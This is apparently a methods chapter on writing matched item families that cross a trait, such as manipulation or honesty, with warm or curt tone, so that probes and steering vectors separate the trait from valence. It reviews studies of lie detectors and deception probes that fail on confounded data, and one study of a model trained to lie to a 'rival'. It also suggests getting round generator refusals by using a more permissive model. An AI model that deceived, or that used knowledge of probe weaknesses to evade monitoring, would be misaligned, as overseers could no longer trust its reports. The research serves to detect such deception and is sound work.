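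The test may also favor unusual scenes, because it keeps those in which trait and valence separate most easily. Guilt that saves a life, for example, is much rarer than guilt that gets someone a free weekend. Borkenau and Ostendorf point out a similar bias in their own criteria, which favor descriptive consistency because they admit only sets in which the descriptive relation is strong. Researchers should therefore report how many scenes they rejected and why, so that readers can judge how well the set represents the everyday trait.

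## Writing four versions of one scene

Once researchers have defined a trait as an act, they can write the four versions of one scene, called an item family, by hand. The versions should differ only in the words that perform the act and the words that set the tone, so the writer starts with the parts that stay the same.

### A manager asks for a weekend shift

The trait in this example is manipulation in the narrow sense used above, where a speaker asking for something presents refusal as a lack of loyalty. Dana manages a garden store and wants Omar, an employee, to work on Saturday because a senior colleague will be away. The writer settles the speaker, the hearer, the request and these facts before drafting. All four versions contain the sentences "We need cover on Saturday" and "Can you take the shift?"

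A single sentence carries the trait. The manipulative Dana says "A loyal member of staff would be there," which implies that refusing would be disloyal. The honest Dana gives her real reason: "A senior member of staff will be away." The two sentences have the same length and nearly the same grammar, and only three of their eight words differ. The tone goes into a separate opening, which the writer copies unchanged into both rows:

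| | Warm | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | "Good morning, Omar, lovely to see you. We need cover on Saturday. A loyal member of staff would be there. Can you take the shift?" | "Stop talking, Omar, and listen to me. We need cover on Saturday. A loyal member of staff would be there. Can you take the shift?" |
| Honest | "Good morning, Omar, lovely to see you. We need cover on Saturday. A senior member of staff will be away. Can you take the shift?" | "Stop talking, Omar, and listen to me. We need cover on Saturday. A senior member of staff will be away. Can you take the shift?" |

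Each version has 25 words, the changed words are in the same places, and the last five words are always the same. Since each opening occurs once with each trait sentence, its effect cancels when the researcher averages over tone. If the writer composed every version from scratch, the warm manipulator might call Omar a star while the warm honest manager only said hello, and the two rows would no longer be equally warm.

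The writer should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under study and replace words until all four versions have the same number. Matching word counts is not enough, because some words take more than one token. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as features that often differ between contrasted prompts and can end up in the direction. They built their prompts from lists of clue words and rejected any pair of lists that differed by more than two tokens, but short handwritten texts can match exactly.

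The honest version also needs something in place of the manipulative sentence, or the direction could simply reflect that one text has an extra sentence. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) guards against this in its study of praise. Some of its replies call the user's question "truly insightful," while others without praise call it "passable," so a remark about the question does not always mean praise.

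Some differences remain in any single family. Here, the manipulative sentence uses the favorable word "loyal" and describes what someone would do, while the honest one uses the fairly neutral word "senior" and reports a fact. Another family can offset both differences by using "Only a disloyal employee would stay home" for manipulation and "Only a new employee would be here" for honesty. In that family, the manipulative sentence contains an unfavorable word, and both sentences describe what someone would do. Moral valence remains unbalanced, as it usually does when a set crosses manipulation only with tone.

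### Ending every version with the same token

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The final question mark comes after all of Dana's speech and is the same in every version, so any difference between the activations there must come from earlier words.

Very small edits do not guarantee this. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used 100 pairs per concept, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad." The sentences have no final period, so the last token is the changed word. An activation taken there contains the model's representation of the word "happy" as well as anything it has inferred about the chef. Adding the same short sentence to the end of both texts would let the researcher take the activation at a token that is the same in both.

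Chat models already have such a place, because a special marker closes each turn. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained their own lie detector on this marker because it has little meaning of its own and is identical in every sample.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested several token positions in Llama 3.3-70B. They used AUROC to measure how well a direction separated replies. AUROC is the chance that a random text with a behavior scores higher than a random text without it, so a perfect direction scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. At the end-of-sequence token, the AUROC was 0.97 for arithmetic and 1.00 for factual claims. Two tokens earlier, it was 0.68 and 0.56, and the cosine between the arithmetic and factual directions was -0.12, down from 0.68. Much of this drop is unsurprising, because in a reply like "I think 18-12 = 5" the deciding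 digit comes at the end, after most of the other tokens. The shared ending therefore has to come after the act, as Dana's request does.

### The same speech, true or false

A researcher can also keep every word of the speech and change only a background fact. This suits honesty, because the same statement can be sincere or a lie. Suppose the text begins "Dana knows that only one person, her deputy, is on leave, and that he returns on Sunday." Dana then tells Omar that a senior member of staff will be away on Saturday, which is true. Changing "Sunday" to "Friday" makes the same statement a lie.

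With only these two texts, "Sunday" always goes with honesty and "Friday" with dishonesty, so a direction could record the day. A second statement fixes this. Dana can reassure Omar that a senior member of staff will be there, so he will not be alone:

| | "A senior member of staff will be away." | "A senior member of staff will be there." |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy returns on Sunday | Honest | Dishonest |
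| The deputy returns on Friday | Dishonest | Honest |

Neither the day nor the statement alone now reveals the trait. Combining these four texts with the warm and curt openings makes eight texts. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a similar arrangement in which a user claims that 18-12 is 5 or 6 and the model answers 5 or 6. The reply "I think 18-12 = 5" is sycophantic if the user claimed 5 but just a mistake if the user claimed 6.

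When only a background fact changes and the speech stays the same, the speech's wording cannot explain any difference in the activations. If the trait is written into the speech instead, a supposed manipulation direction may respond mainly to words like "loyal." But a background fact has an effect only if the model works out what it implies about the speech. A small model might not connect the deputy's return with Dana's statement, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about whether it represents honesty. The method also works only for traits that depend on facts, such as lying or undeserved praise. It does not work for appeals to loyalty, because a speech that appeals to loyalty does so whether or not the deputy has returned.

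Differences in background can also reveal the answer. von Klinski and colleagues tested published lie detectors on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. The false answers followed an instruction to play the character, while the true ones followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a detector could tell them apart by the prompt alone. Most detectors had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3-70B. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, one detector fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33, while two others hardly changed. Under the shared prompt, true answers were also less likely and went against the instructions, so the missing cue may not explain the whole decline.

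*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a sharper example, with trials that differ in a single background word. A version of Google's Gemma-2-9B learned through reinforcement learning to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival." Jayabahu trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recover the secret number from ally trials. On rival trials its AUROC was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. The true number and the expected answer are always the same on ally trials, so the training data could not determine which one the probe should track. A probe trained on both ally trials and rival trials, where the number and the answer differ, scored 1.000. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the added contrast may not explain all the improvement.

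Researchers should vary the wording of the background too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built deception probes from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training data. The paper attributes this to instructions capturing the intent to deceive, while the data supply only its content. But the same figures could arise if the probes partly tracked the wording of the instructions, which is shared by every pair in a training set.

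### What ordinary prompt pairs also change

Most published prompt pairs are much looser than Dana's speech. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used templates to make 50 pairs for each of five traits. They averaged the differences in activation at the final token of the prompts. Three of their example pairs show how much else can vary:

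| Trait | Prompts | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respond diplomatically to criticism from a colleague." versus "Reply bluntly to someone who criticized you." | The critic is a colleague or an unspecified person. Only the blunt prompt says who was criticized. The verbs, grammar and final words differ. |
| Formality | "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance." versus "Text a friend about how the quarter went." | The medium is email or text message. Only the informal prompt mentions a friend. The grammar, length and final words differ. |
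| Truthfulness | "Provide an accurate factual summary of this event." versus "Make up plausible-sounding details about this event." | The task is to summarize or to invent. One asks for an overview and the other for details. Inventing facts also sounds worse. |

The politeness direction may therefore also capture the difference between colleagues and strangers, and the formality direction may also capture friendship. The two truthfulness prompts at least end with the same two words. But all six prompts are instructions, so their final activations probably reflect the task the model is about to perform as well as the trait. A more closely matched formality pair would keep the same email and recipient and change only "formal" to "informal."

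Successful steering would not prove that the pairs were clean. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions at right angles to their steering vectors, classifiers scored the models' output almost the same as without them, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B. A vector could contain much besides the intended trait without the classifiers detecting it. The outputs did change, however. In a separate test on the Qwen model, a random direction as long as the steering vector moved the model's scores for possible next tokens about as far as the steering vector did.

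Careful surface matching does not remove valence either. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits and matched them for length, topic and syntax. But their descriptions of low conscientiousness include "careless," "negligent" and "sloppy." Sentences about such a person will usually sound worse than sentences about an organized one, even when they are the same length.

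### Adding a neutral tone

To see how the warm and curt versions each differ from ordinary speech, and not only from each other, the writer can add a neutral opening of the same length, such as "One question, Omar, about the work schedule." This increases the family from four versions to six.

Let W, N and C be the average activations for the warm, neutral and curt versions. If tone varied along a single line with neutral speech in the middle, W - N and C - N would be exact opposites. Any part they have in common reflects something that warm and curt speech share and neutral speech lacks, such as emotional intensity. Half their sum, (W + C)/2 - N, measures this common part.

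Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, studied outcome valence using good, bad and neutral versions of the same scene. For example, a student reports being accepted into a PhD program, being rejected from it, or just receiving an email about it. The dataset has 100 good-news texts and 100 bad-news texts about academia, careers and personal life, and each neutral text is the baseline for one of each. Venkatesh copied activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's next word shifted toward words like "congratulations." In three small models, the largest effect came 53 to 66% of the way through the layers for good news and 14 to 27% for bad news.

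This difference in depth is less certain than it looks. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score, but bad news should lower the score. If the calculation keeps the sign, the early peak may mark a layer where bad news had little effect.

The neutral texts also need work. In one career example, the good news is a renewed contract with a raise and the bad news is a dismissal. The neutral version is "My contract renewal came through this week," which sounds like good news. A baseline that is too favorable makes the effect of good news seem smaller and the effect of bad news seem larger, although it does not change W - C. The three texts also differ in length, at nine, twelve and seven words. Venkatesh added padding before the shorter texts so that the last token was always a real one, but this aligns only their endings.

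### How many families to write

Published sets are only a rough guide to how many families to write. Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 pairs per trait, and Li and colleagues used 200. If the families are independent, an average over 200 has half the random error of an average over 50. But adding families doesn't remove a difference that they all share, such as the word "loyal" in every manipulative version.

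*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes a related problem with edited training data, where editors who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that matter. The families for manipulation should therefore express the appeal to loyalty in many ways, such as "After ten years, I thought I could count on you," and vary the relationship, the request and the setting. The tone words can follow the trait sentence in half of the families. Near-copies add little, and Wang and colleagues merged pairs when their clue lists for the same word shared more than 85% of their tokens.

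When researchers divide the texts into a training set and a test set, they must keep each family together. Suppose they randomly assign 80% of the texts to training. The chance that all three siblings of a test text also land in the test set is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of test texts would therefore have a sibling in the training set, and about 80% would have the sibling with exactly the same trait sentence there. A probe could then succeed by recognizing the sentence "A loyal member of staff would be there." Families that share distinctive phrases should also go in the same set. Jayabahu notes that a random split of trials can put the same prompt configuration in both sets, so good results do not establish that a probe works with new templates.

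### Keeping every version natural

Some combinations are harder to write than others. For example, "Lovely to see you" can sound sarcastic when a hint about loyalty follows it, and then the version meant to be warm no longer is. A reader who sees all four versions side by side may miss this, so the writer should show people one version at a time and ask whether someone might really say it. A formal study can collect ratings later.

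One awkward version affects every estimate. If the awkwardness adds a vector u to the curt honest cell alone, the difference between manipulation and honesty changes from 2A to 2A - u/2, and the tone difference changes from 2V to 2V - u/2. The writer should repair or discard the whole family, because dropping only the awkward version would leave the factors unbalanced.

The writer can also check the probability that a model assigns to each text. The average should be similar across the cells, because a probe can detect how likely the text is instead of the trait. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which false answers were more likely than true ones, and the AUROC of one lie detector fell to 0.40. Speech can still sound unnatural when the probabilities are equal, but the writer can use a large gap to find the cell to reread.

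Keeping edits small can make the language less natural. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They generated looser rewrites to train sentiment classifiers, and in some settings these worked better as training data than rewrites by people. But they wanted a classifier that could handle varied language, and loose rewrites would bring back the differences that a minimal pair is meant to remove. A set of families can combine small edits with varied language if the four versions of each scene match closely and the scenes differ widely.

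### Earlier uses of small edits

Researchers in language processing developed these methods to find out whether classifiers had learned a task or only its superficial patterns. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to turn positive movie reviews into negative ones and negative reviews into positive ones. Each edited review had to fit its new label, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the edited ones. After training on both kinds, it correctly classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited reviews.

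The team also edited pairs of sentences in which the first may support or contradict the second. Some workers changed only the first sentence and others only the second. This was an early form of the choice between changing a scene's background and changing its speech. Other workers then checked the labels.

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to test examples from ten datasets. The edits usually changed the correct answer but kept the quirks of the original wording. Models did up to 25% worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests. For many of the datasets, roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work. Gardner and colleagues cite 2011 work by Levesque and others as a forerunner.

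They also advise against consulting a model while writing, since the examples may then reflect that model's peculiarities. Wang and colleagues did consult their model, and dropped pairs that it did not separate well. This favors pairs that differ clearly inside the model, even if the difference comes from an accident of wording. Someone writing a crossed set should therefore finish the families before looking at any activations.

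Contrast sets usually change only the correct answer. In Kaushik's movie reviews, that answer was the valence, so the edits could not separate a trait from its valence. The crossed set adds a second edit that changes the valence and leaves the trait alone. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but cannot confirm that it is right, because no one can write every relevant variation. The crossed set has the same limit.

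## Having a language model produce the versions

Two hundred item families contain 800 texts, which is a lot to write by hand. A language model (the generator) can produce them quickly, but it also fills in every detail that its instructions leave open. How much the instructions leave open depends on the method.

One method uses system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. The researcher tells the model to show the trait in one prompt and its opposite in another, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second method is rewriting, in which a language model edits a finished text to fit each cell. In a third, the researcher writes a template with gaps, and a program fills them with phrases from a list.

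| Method | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed system prompts | The question and the model that answers it | The whole answer, including its content, length and tone |
| Rewriting | The scene and, if the generator obeys, every word outside the edit | The edited words and anything else the generator alters |
| Template | Every word outside the gaps | Only the phrases in the gaps |

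Templates give the tightest control, but the texts soon sound alike. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, combined a template with rewriting to simulate users who change their minds. A program built each message from stored facts and stock phrases such as "One more thing." For one set of tasks, a language model then rewrote the messages to sound more natural. A checker searched each rewritten message for every number, name and quotation in the original. If any were missing, the model received a list of them and tried again. If it failed again, the program's message was kept. This check protects the facts but not the tone, because most words that make a message warm or cold are not numbers or names.

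System prompts give the generating model the most control over the text. This helps a researcher who is building a monitor for that model, because the texts show how the model itself talks when it manipulates or flatters.

### From a trait word to a direction

Most recent work on character traits uses system prompts. *The Assistant Axis* applied the method to 240 traits:

1. The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up the list of traits, each with a short description.
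2. For each trait, a prompt template told the generator to write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair commands the trait, and the other commands the opposing behavior. The template also asked for 40 questions that might bring out the trait without mentioning it.
3. The model under study answered questions under both kinds of prompt, 2,400 times per trait.
4. A judge, which is another language model, scored each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present) or labeled it a refusal.
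5. The researchers kept a trait only if at least ten pairs had scores at least 50 points apart.
6. They computed each direction as a difference in means, using activations averaged over all tokens of the answers.

The second step requires opposing behavior, which is a problem for a trait like manipulation because the ordinary opposite of a bad trait is usually a good one, as Peabody's tables showed. A generator told to produce the opposite of manipulation will probably ask for answers that are both honest and kind, and the judge's score cannot separate the two changes.

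Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used a smaller version of the method, with seven traits, five prompts for each direction and 20 questions. Their judge had to give an answer at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They paired evil with good and apathetic with empathetic, and their sample prompt for evil calls for harming people and causing suffering.

They then steered models that were grading school answers. Steering toward evil or impolite made the grading harsher, while steering toward good or optimistic made it more lenient. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, steering away from evil raised the average grade by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grading a science answer has little to do with causing suffering, so the result is consistent with a direction that contains general approval and disapproval. It does not prove this, since a model playing an evil examiner might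 also grade harshly.

Score thresholds vary in strictness. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair if the positive answer scored at least 50 and the negative one less than 50, so scores of 51 and 49 would pass. The 50-point gap in *The Assistant Axis* guarantees a clear difference in the trait, but neither rule limits other differences between the answers. Changing the generator does not ensure that the answers differ only in the trait either. *PERSONA* (2026) had several models write the system prompts for Llama-3-8B and reports that the resulting directions worked well even when a small open model wrote the prompts. However, it tested how well steering produced a personality, and a direction can do that while also carrying valence.

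A researcher who needs the model's own answers can still cross the factors by writing four system prompts, each combining an instruction about the act with one about the tone. The answers will differ in content, so the researcher needs many questions. The system prompts should be removed before recording so that the instructions do not affect the activations.

### Rewriting one text into four cells

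Rewriting keeps the content much closer. A typical instruction, from *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), is to make the smallest change that reverses the sentiment of a restaurant review while preserving its structure. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided the task into steps. The model first finds the words responsible for the label, then replaces them and keeps the rest. Both approaches let the model choose which words to change, but for a crossed set the researcher should choose them.

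Suppose Priya wants her brother Sam to drive her to the airport. Manipulation again means presenting a refusal as a lack of love or loyalty. The source text is "Sam, I have one quick question. I need a lift to the airport on Friday. The airport is forty miles from my house. Can you drive me?" Sentence 1 will set the tone, and sentence 3 will contain the act. The table gives a complete instruction for each cell.

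| Cell | Instruction | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, warm | "Replace sentence 3 with eight words that present a refusal as a lack of love. Replace sentence 1 with six words that greet Sam kindly. Copy the rest exactly." | "Sam, it's lovely to see you." "A caring brother would say yes without thinking." |
| Manipulative, curt | "Replace sentence 3 with eight words that present a refusal as a lack of love. Replace sentence 1 with six words that order Sam to pay attention. Copy the rest exactly." | "Sam, put that stupid phone down." "A caring brother would say yes without thinking." |
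| Honest, warm | "Replace sentence 3 with eight words that give Priya's real reason, which is that she works late. Replace sentence 1 with six words that greet Sam kindly. Copy the rest exactly." | "Sam, it's lovely to see you." "The last train leaves before I finish work." |
| Honest, curt | "Replace sentence 3 with eight words that give Priya's real reason, which is that she works late. Replace sentence 1 with six words that order Sam to pay attention. Copy the rest exactly." | "Sam, put that stupid phone down." "The last train leaves before I finish work." |

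The instructions never use the words "manipulative" or "honest," so the output does not depend on how the generator interprets them. Each part of an instruction applies to two cells, but the generator should carry it out only once, and a program then copies the new sentence into the other cell.

The generator should write the two versions of sentence 3 first, because a family is useless if the act fails. It should write the openings in a separate conversation that contains only the source text. If that conversation included the appeal to love, the generator might produce a sugary greeting for the manipulator and a plainer one for the honest speaker. All four versions replace sentences 1 and 3 of the source, so they have the same number of edits. If the source served as the honest version, the trait would be confounded with having a machine-written sentence.

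The model may edit up to eight words for the act and six for the tone, or 14 of the 27 words in total. A percentage limit would work badly for short texts, since a single sentence may be a third of the text. It is simpler to list the sentences that may change and set a length for each.

In some texts, such as a long complaint, the anger may run through every paragraph. The generator then has to revise the tone throughout the text, and the researcher can lock only the sentences that state the act and the facts.

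### How rewrites go wrong

Most evidence about rewriting comes from counterfactuals, which are texts a model has edited to change their label, for example from positive to negative. Many of the errors in these edits are unrelated to valence.

The simplest error a model can make is to return the text unchanged. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit texts in six languages. On average, the models returned the text unchanged in 6.7% of cases when asked to change its topic and in 2.1% when asked to change whether one sentence follows from another.

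Far more edits changed the text but not the label. In English, 87 to 92% of the topic edits changed a separate classifier's prediction, but only 43 to 51% of the edits to sentence pairs did. Even topic edits that changed the prediction often left the true topic unchanged, because the generator had revised too little. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 90 people, rather than a classifier, labeled the edited texts. They judged that 42 to 73% of the edits to movie-review sentences had reversed the sentiment, depending on the generator and method.

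*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* also describes two errors of meaning. In bare negation, the generator only adds "not", which often fails to change the label. Priya's line would become "A caring brother would not say yes without thinking," which is still an appeal to love. In contradiction, the new words conflict with the old ones. For example, a text may report an event and also say that someone prohibited it. A rewrite of Priya's request could similarly add that she has already booked a taxi.

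Other edits are incomplete or reversed. *iFlip* (2026) found that older methods often changed only some mentions of a person or thing, so the label stayed the same. Li, Xu and colleagues checked 100 GPT-3.5 edits meant to change the relation between two things and found that reversing the two was one of the main errors. In a scene, this could turn the speaker who applies pressure into the one who feels it.

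Language models also tend to change too much. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, compared how people and models reversed the sentiment of movie reviews. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original review into the new one, and divided by the length of the original.

| Editor | Labels changed | Edits per original token |
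|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers | 86% | 0.14 |
| Experts | 81% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 0.29 |
| Mistral 56B | 95% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 93% | 1.37 |

The models that changed the label most often also made the most edits, and Llama 2 made more edits than the reviews had tokens. Current models probably keep closer to a limit on edits, but *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) still found excessive edits when it had a model insert flaws into scientific papers. Human annotators found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the argument as intended and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal.

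Filtering the generated versions helps. For *UNMASK* (2026), a language model screened edits meant to remove one feature of a text without changing its label. A person then audited 100 of the accepted edits and found that 98 removed the feature correctly and 94 kept the label.

These rates are for single texts. The rate for families is lower because one faulty version spoils all four. If 94% of versions are sound and errors are independent, 78% of families are sound (0.94⁴). If 79.4% of versions are sound, 40% of families are.

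### Checking that only the intended words changed

Tack and colleagues built a strict check for small edits. Their simulated users sometimes gave a wrong detail and corrected it later, so a generator had to produce wrong details that differed from the right ones in a single value. The generator returned the altered statement, the old value and the new value. A verifier, GPT 5.1, accepted the altered statement only if replacing the old value with the new one in the original statement reproduced it, ignoring trivial differences such as spacing. The verifier rejected deletions and additions, such as replacing "48" with "48 of her closest friends." The new value also had to be about as long as the old one.

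For a crossed set, an ordinary program can do most of this more reliably than a language model:

1. It removes sentences 1 and 3 from all four versions and rejects the family if the remaining text differs by even one character.
2. It confirms that both manipulative versions have the same sentence 3, and likewise the two honest ones. It then confirms that both warm versions have the same sentence 1, and likewise the two curt ones.
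3. It confirms that all four versions have the same number of tokens.

Checks can be looser when the edits are less constrained. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) accepted rewrites with 0.75 to 1.30 times as many words as the original, which would allow 21 to 35 words for Priya's 27. That project also used exact edits where possible. In math problems that contained someone's opinion about the answer, it replaced or removed only the opinion sentence.

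A program cannot check whether the new sentence performs the act, so this check needs a judge. The model that wrote the sentence should not be the judge. In *Truth or Twist?*, the judges that agreed best with people came from a different model family and had no extra training on the task. But even the best judge's estimate of the share of labels that had changed was off by an average of 22.78 percentage points, so people should read at least a sample.

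The judge should also not know the intended answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4 human-written sentence pairs with false labels, and it agreed with about 40% of the labels. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better when they chose the labels themselves. For Priya's family, the judge could read one version at a time and choose whether the speaker gives a practical reason, presents a refusal as a lack of love, or does neither. Even a family that passes this check may contain a valence leak, since "caring" is a kinder word than "last."

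### Refusals and softened manipulation

Safety training makes some models refuse to write the trait-present versions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used system prompts to study 53 traits. When the prompt contained the word "evil," gpt-oss-20b refused to write any positive examples, which left nothing to compare with the negative ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Llama 2 likewise could not produce counterfactuals for hate speech.

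A generator may also comply but write something milder than the researcher wanted, such as "It would mean a lot to me" instead of an appeal to love. This is harder to notice than a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred its own hate-speech edits to those written by people, and suggest that safety training is the reason, since its own edits contained nothing harmful. Its edits also changed the label less often than people's did (77% compared with 87%).

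Softening does the most damage when it affects one cell more than the others. Suppose the generator writes warm manipulation at full strength but softens curt manipulation until it lies halfway between manipulation and honesty. In the notation used above, with no true interaction, the trait difference shrinks from 2A to 1.5A. The tone difference changes from 2V to 2V + A/2, so the supposed tone direction now contains some manipulation. The data also contain an interaction of A/4 that does not exist in the model under study. A judge that only reports whether the act is present could miss the softening. It should also rate how strong the act is in each version, so that the researcher can compare the cells.

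Asking for an act instead of a trait should prevent many refusals, because asking what a caring brother would do is an ordinary request. Asking for only the one sentence and explaining that it is for research on detecting manipulation also helps. If the generator still refuses, the researcher can write that sentence by hand, but should then write its honest counterpart by hand too, so that the trait doesn't correlate with human authorship. For the same reason, a more permissive model should write the whole family, not just the cells that the first model refused. If the researcher drops the family instead, they should record which cell caused the refusal.

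## How the generating model brings valence back in

A generator can follow every instruction about the act and the tone and still write manipulative versions that sound nastier than the honest ones. This is a valence leak, meaning that the trait-present and trait-absent versions differ in valence when the researcher meant them to match. Averaging over the warm and curt versions does not cancel the leak if the manipulative text is nastier in both tones.

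According to *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an instruction to change one concept in a text may also change others that usually accompany it, because a language model learns which words go together in real texts. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues found substantial bias when they estimated the effect of a text feature without separating it from the rest of the text. Neither paper is about manipulation, but the same problem may arise there because manipulation and hostility often occur together in fiction and in complaints about other people.

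### Trait names that carry blame

A word like "manipulative" is an accusation, so a prompt that contains it may produce a nastier text than one that names an act. Geng and colleagues provide the best measurements of how such words affect the generated text. They tried three kinds of prompt. The trait word alone often failed to produce strong examples of harmful traits, and adding a character's name solved that problem. The name alone fell short on five of the 54 scales with a harmful end.

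The wording of the prompt therefore affects which texts exist. But these figures count missing texts and don't measure how unpleasant the remaining ones are. Geng and colleagues also compared the similarities among the model's trait directions with the similarities among the traits in human ratings of characters. Over the 220 traits for which all three prompts worked, the correlation was 0.635 when the prompt gave only the trait word, 0.707 when it gave only the character, and 0.775 when it gave both. The character may help the model express the trait, or the character's wider reputation may affect both the text and the human ratings. The claim that blame in a trait name makes the text nastier is thus an inference.

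Similarity between directions cannot show whether valence has leaked into them either. *PERSONA* reports a cosine of 0.751 between its directions for calm and dependable, and attributes it to stereotypes in the training data. Since both words are compliments, a valence leak could produce the same overlap. But valence cannot be the only cause of overlap, because the directions for outgoing and careless had a cosine of 0.635 and only one of those words is favorable. Measuring how much valence contributes would require rating the valence of the texts used to derive the directions.

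### Manipulators who sound hostile

Some evidence shows generators replacing manipulation with hostility. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model to act as an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. Other language models then looked for inconsistencies with the profile, and each inconsistency lowered the score according to its severity.

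The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, where characters begin to put themselves first and manipulation becomes useful to them. Models lost the most points on traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful," and often replaced subtle malice with superficial aggression. In the request for a lift, Priya would then insult Sam when the researcher wanted her to appeal to his love for his sister.

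However, the scores measure faithfulness to a character, not hostility. Hostility also suits a villain's scene more than it suits a request for a lift. The models date from 2025 and differed considerably, with GLM-4.6 scoring 2.96 on villains. The study is therefore evidence for this route but doesn't show how large the leak would be in a crossed set. Generators can also write manipulation that is too mild, so a researcher should measure the direction of the leak rather than assume it.

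There is less evidence that generators make honesty sound kind. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) found that some models' texts leaned strongly toward particular levels of agreeableness and neuroticism, even when prompted for the opposite. A generator that leans toward agreeable text would have trouble writing the curt honest cell, and might turn "Stop talking and listen" into "Could I have your attention?" This is again an inference, because the study did not compare honest and manipulative speakers.

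### Drift in the wording of rewrites

Rewriting can also change valence when nobody asked for a change of tone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and an expert's comments on each. The students had revised their essays in response to the comments. The team gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then counted words that a standard dictionary links to emotions.

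The students' revisions typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%, while the models increased positive words by 37 to 54% and negative words by 24 to 38%. The models' revisions also shifted the essays' meaning in the same direction, even when they were told to make only minimal edits. Under that instruction, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives, the words most likely to praise or blame.

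Other studies found drift in both directions. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that descriptions of imaginary people became more positive as the model supplied more of the detail. In one example from *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), a Llama paraphrase lowered a news text's negative score from 0.58 to 0.08 and raised its positive score from 0.01 to 0.21. But when Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments for *CLEAR* (2025), 46% of the texts became clearly more negative and 27% became clearly more positive. The average text had been mildly positive and moved slightly toward neutral.

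A drift that is the same in every cell leaves the difference between manipulation and honesty unchanged. A pull toward neutral would bring the warm and curt versions closer together, which weakens the tone factor, but the trait factor would stay balanced if both rows were affected equally. Valence leaks into the trait contrast only if the drift differs between the rows, for example if the generator makes an honest request more positive but leaves a manipulative appeal to loyalty as it is. None of these four studies compared manipulative with honest texts, so they show that the drift occurs but not whether it differs between the rows.

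### Filters that keep the most extreme examples

The judge models that filter generated texts can add valence too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used the lenient threshold of 50 described above, but even a lenient filter will keep a larger share of hostile texts if the judge gives them higher scores for manipulation.

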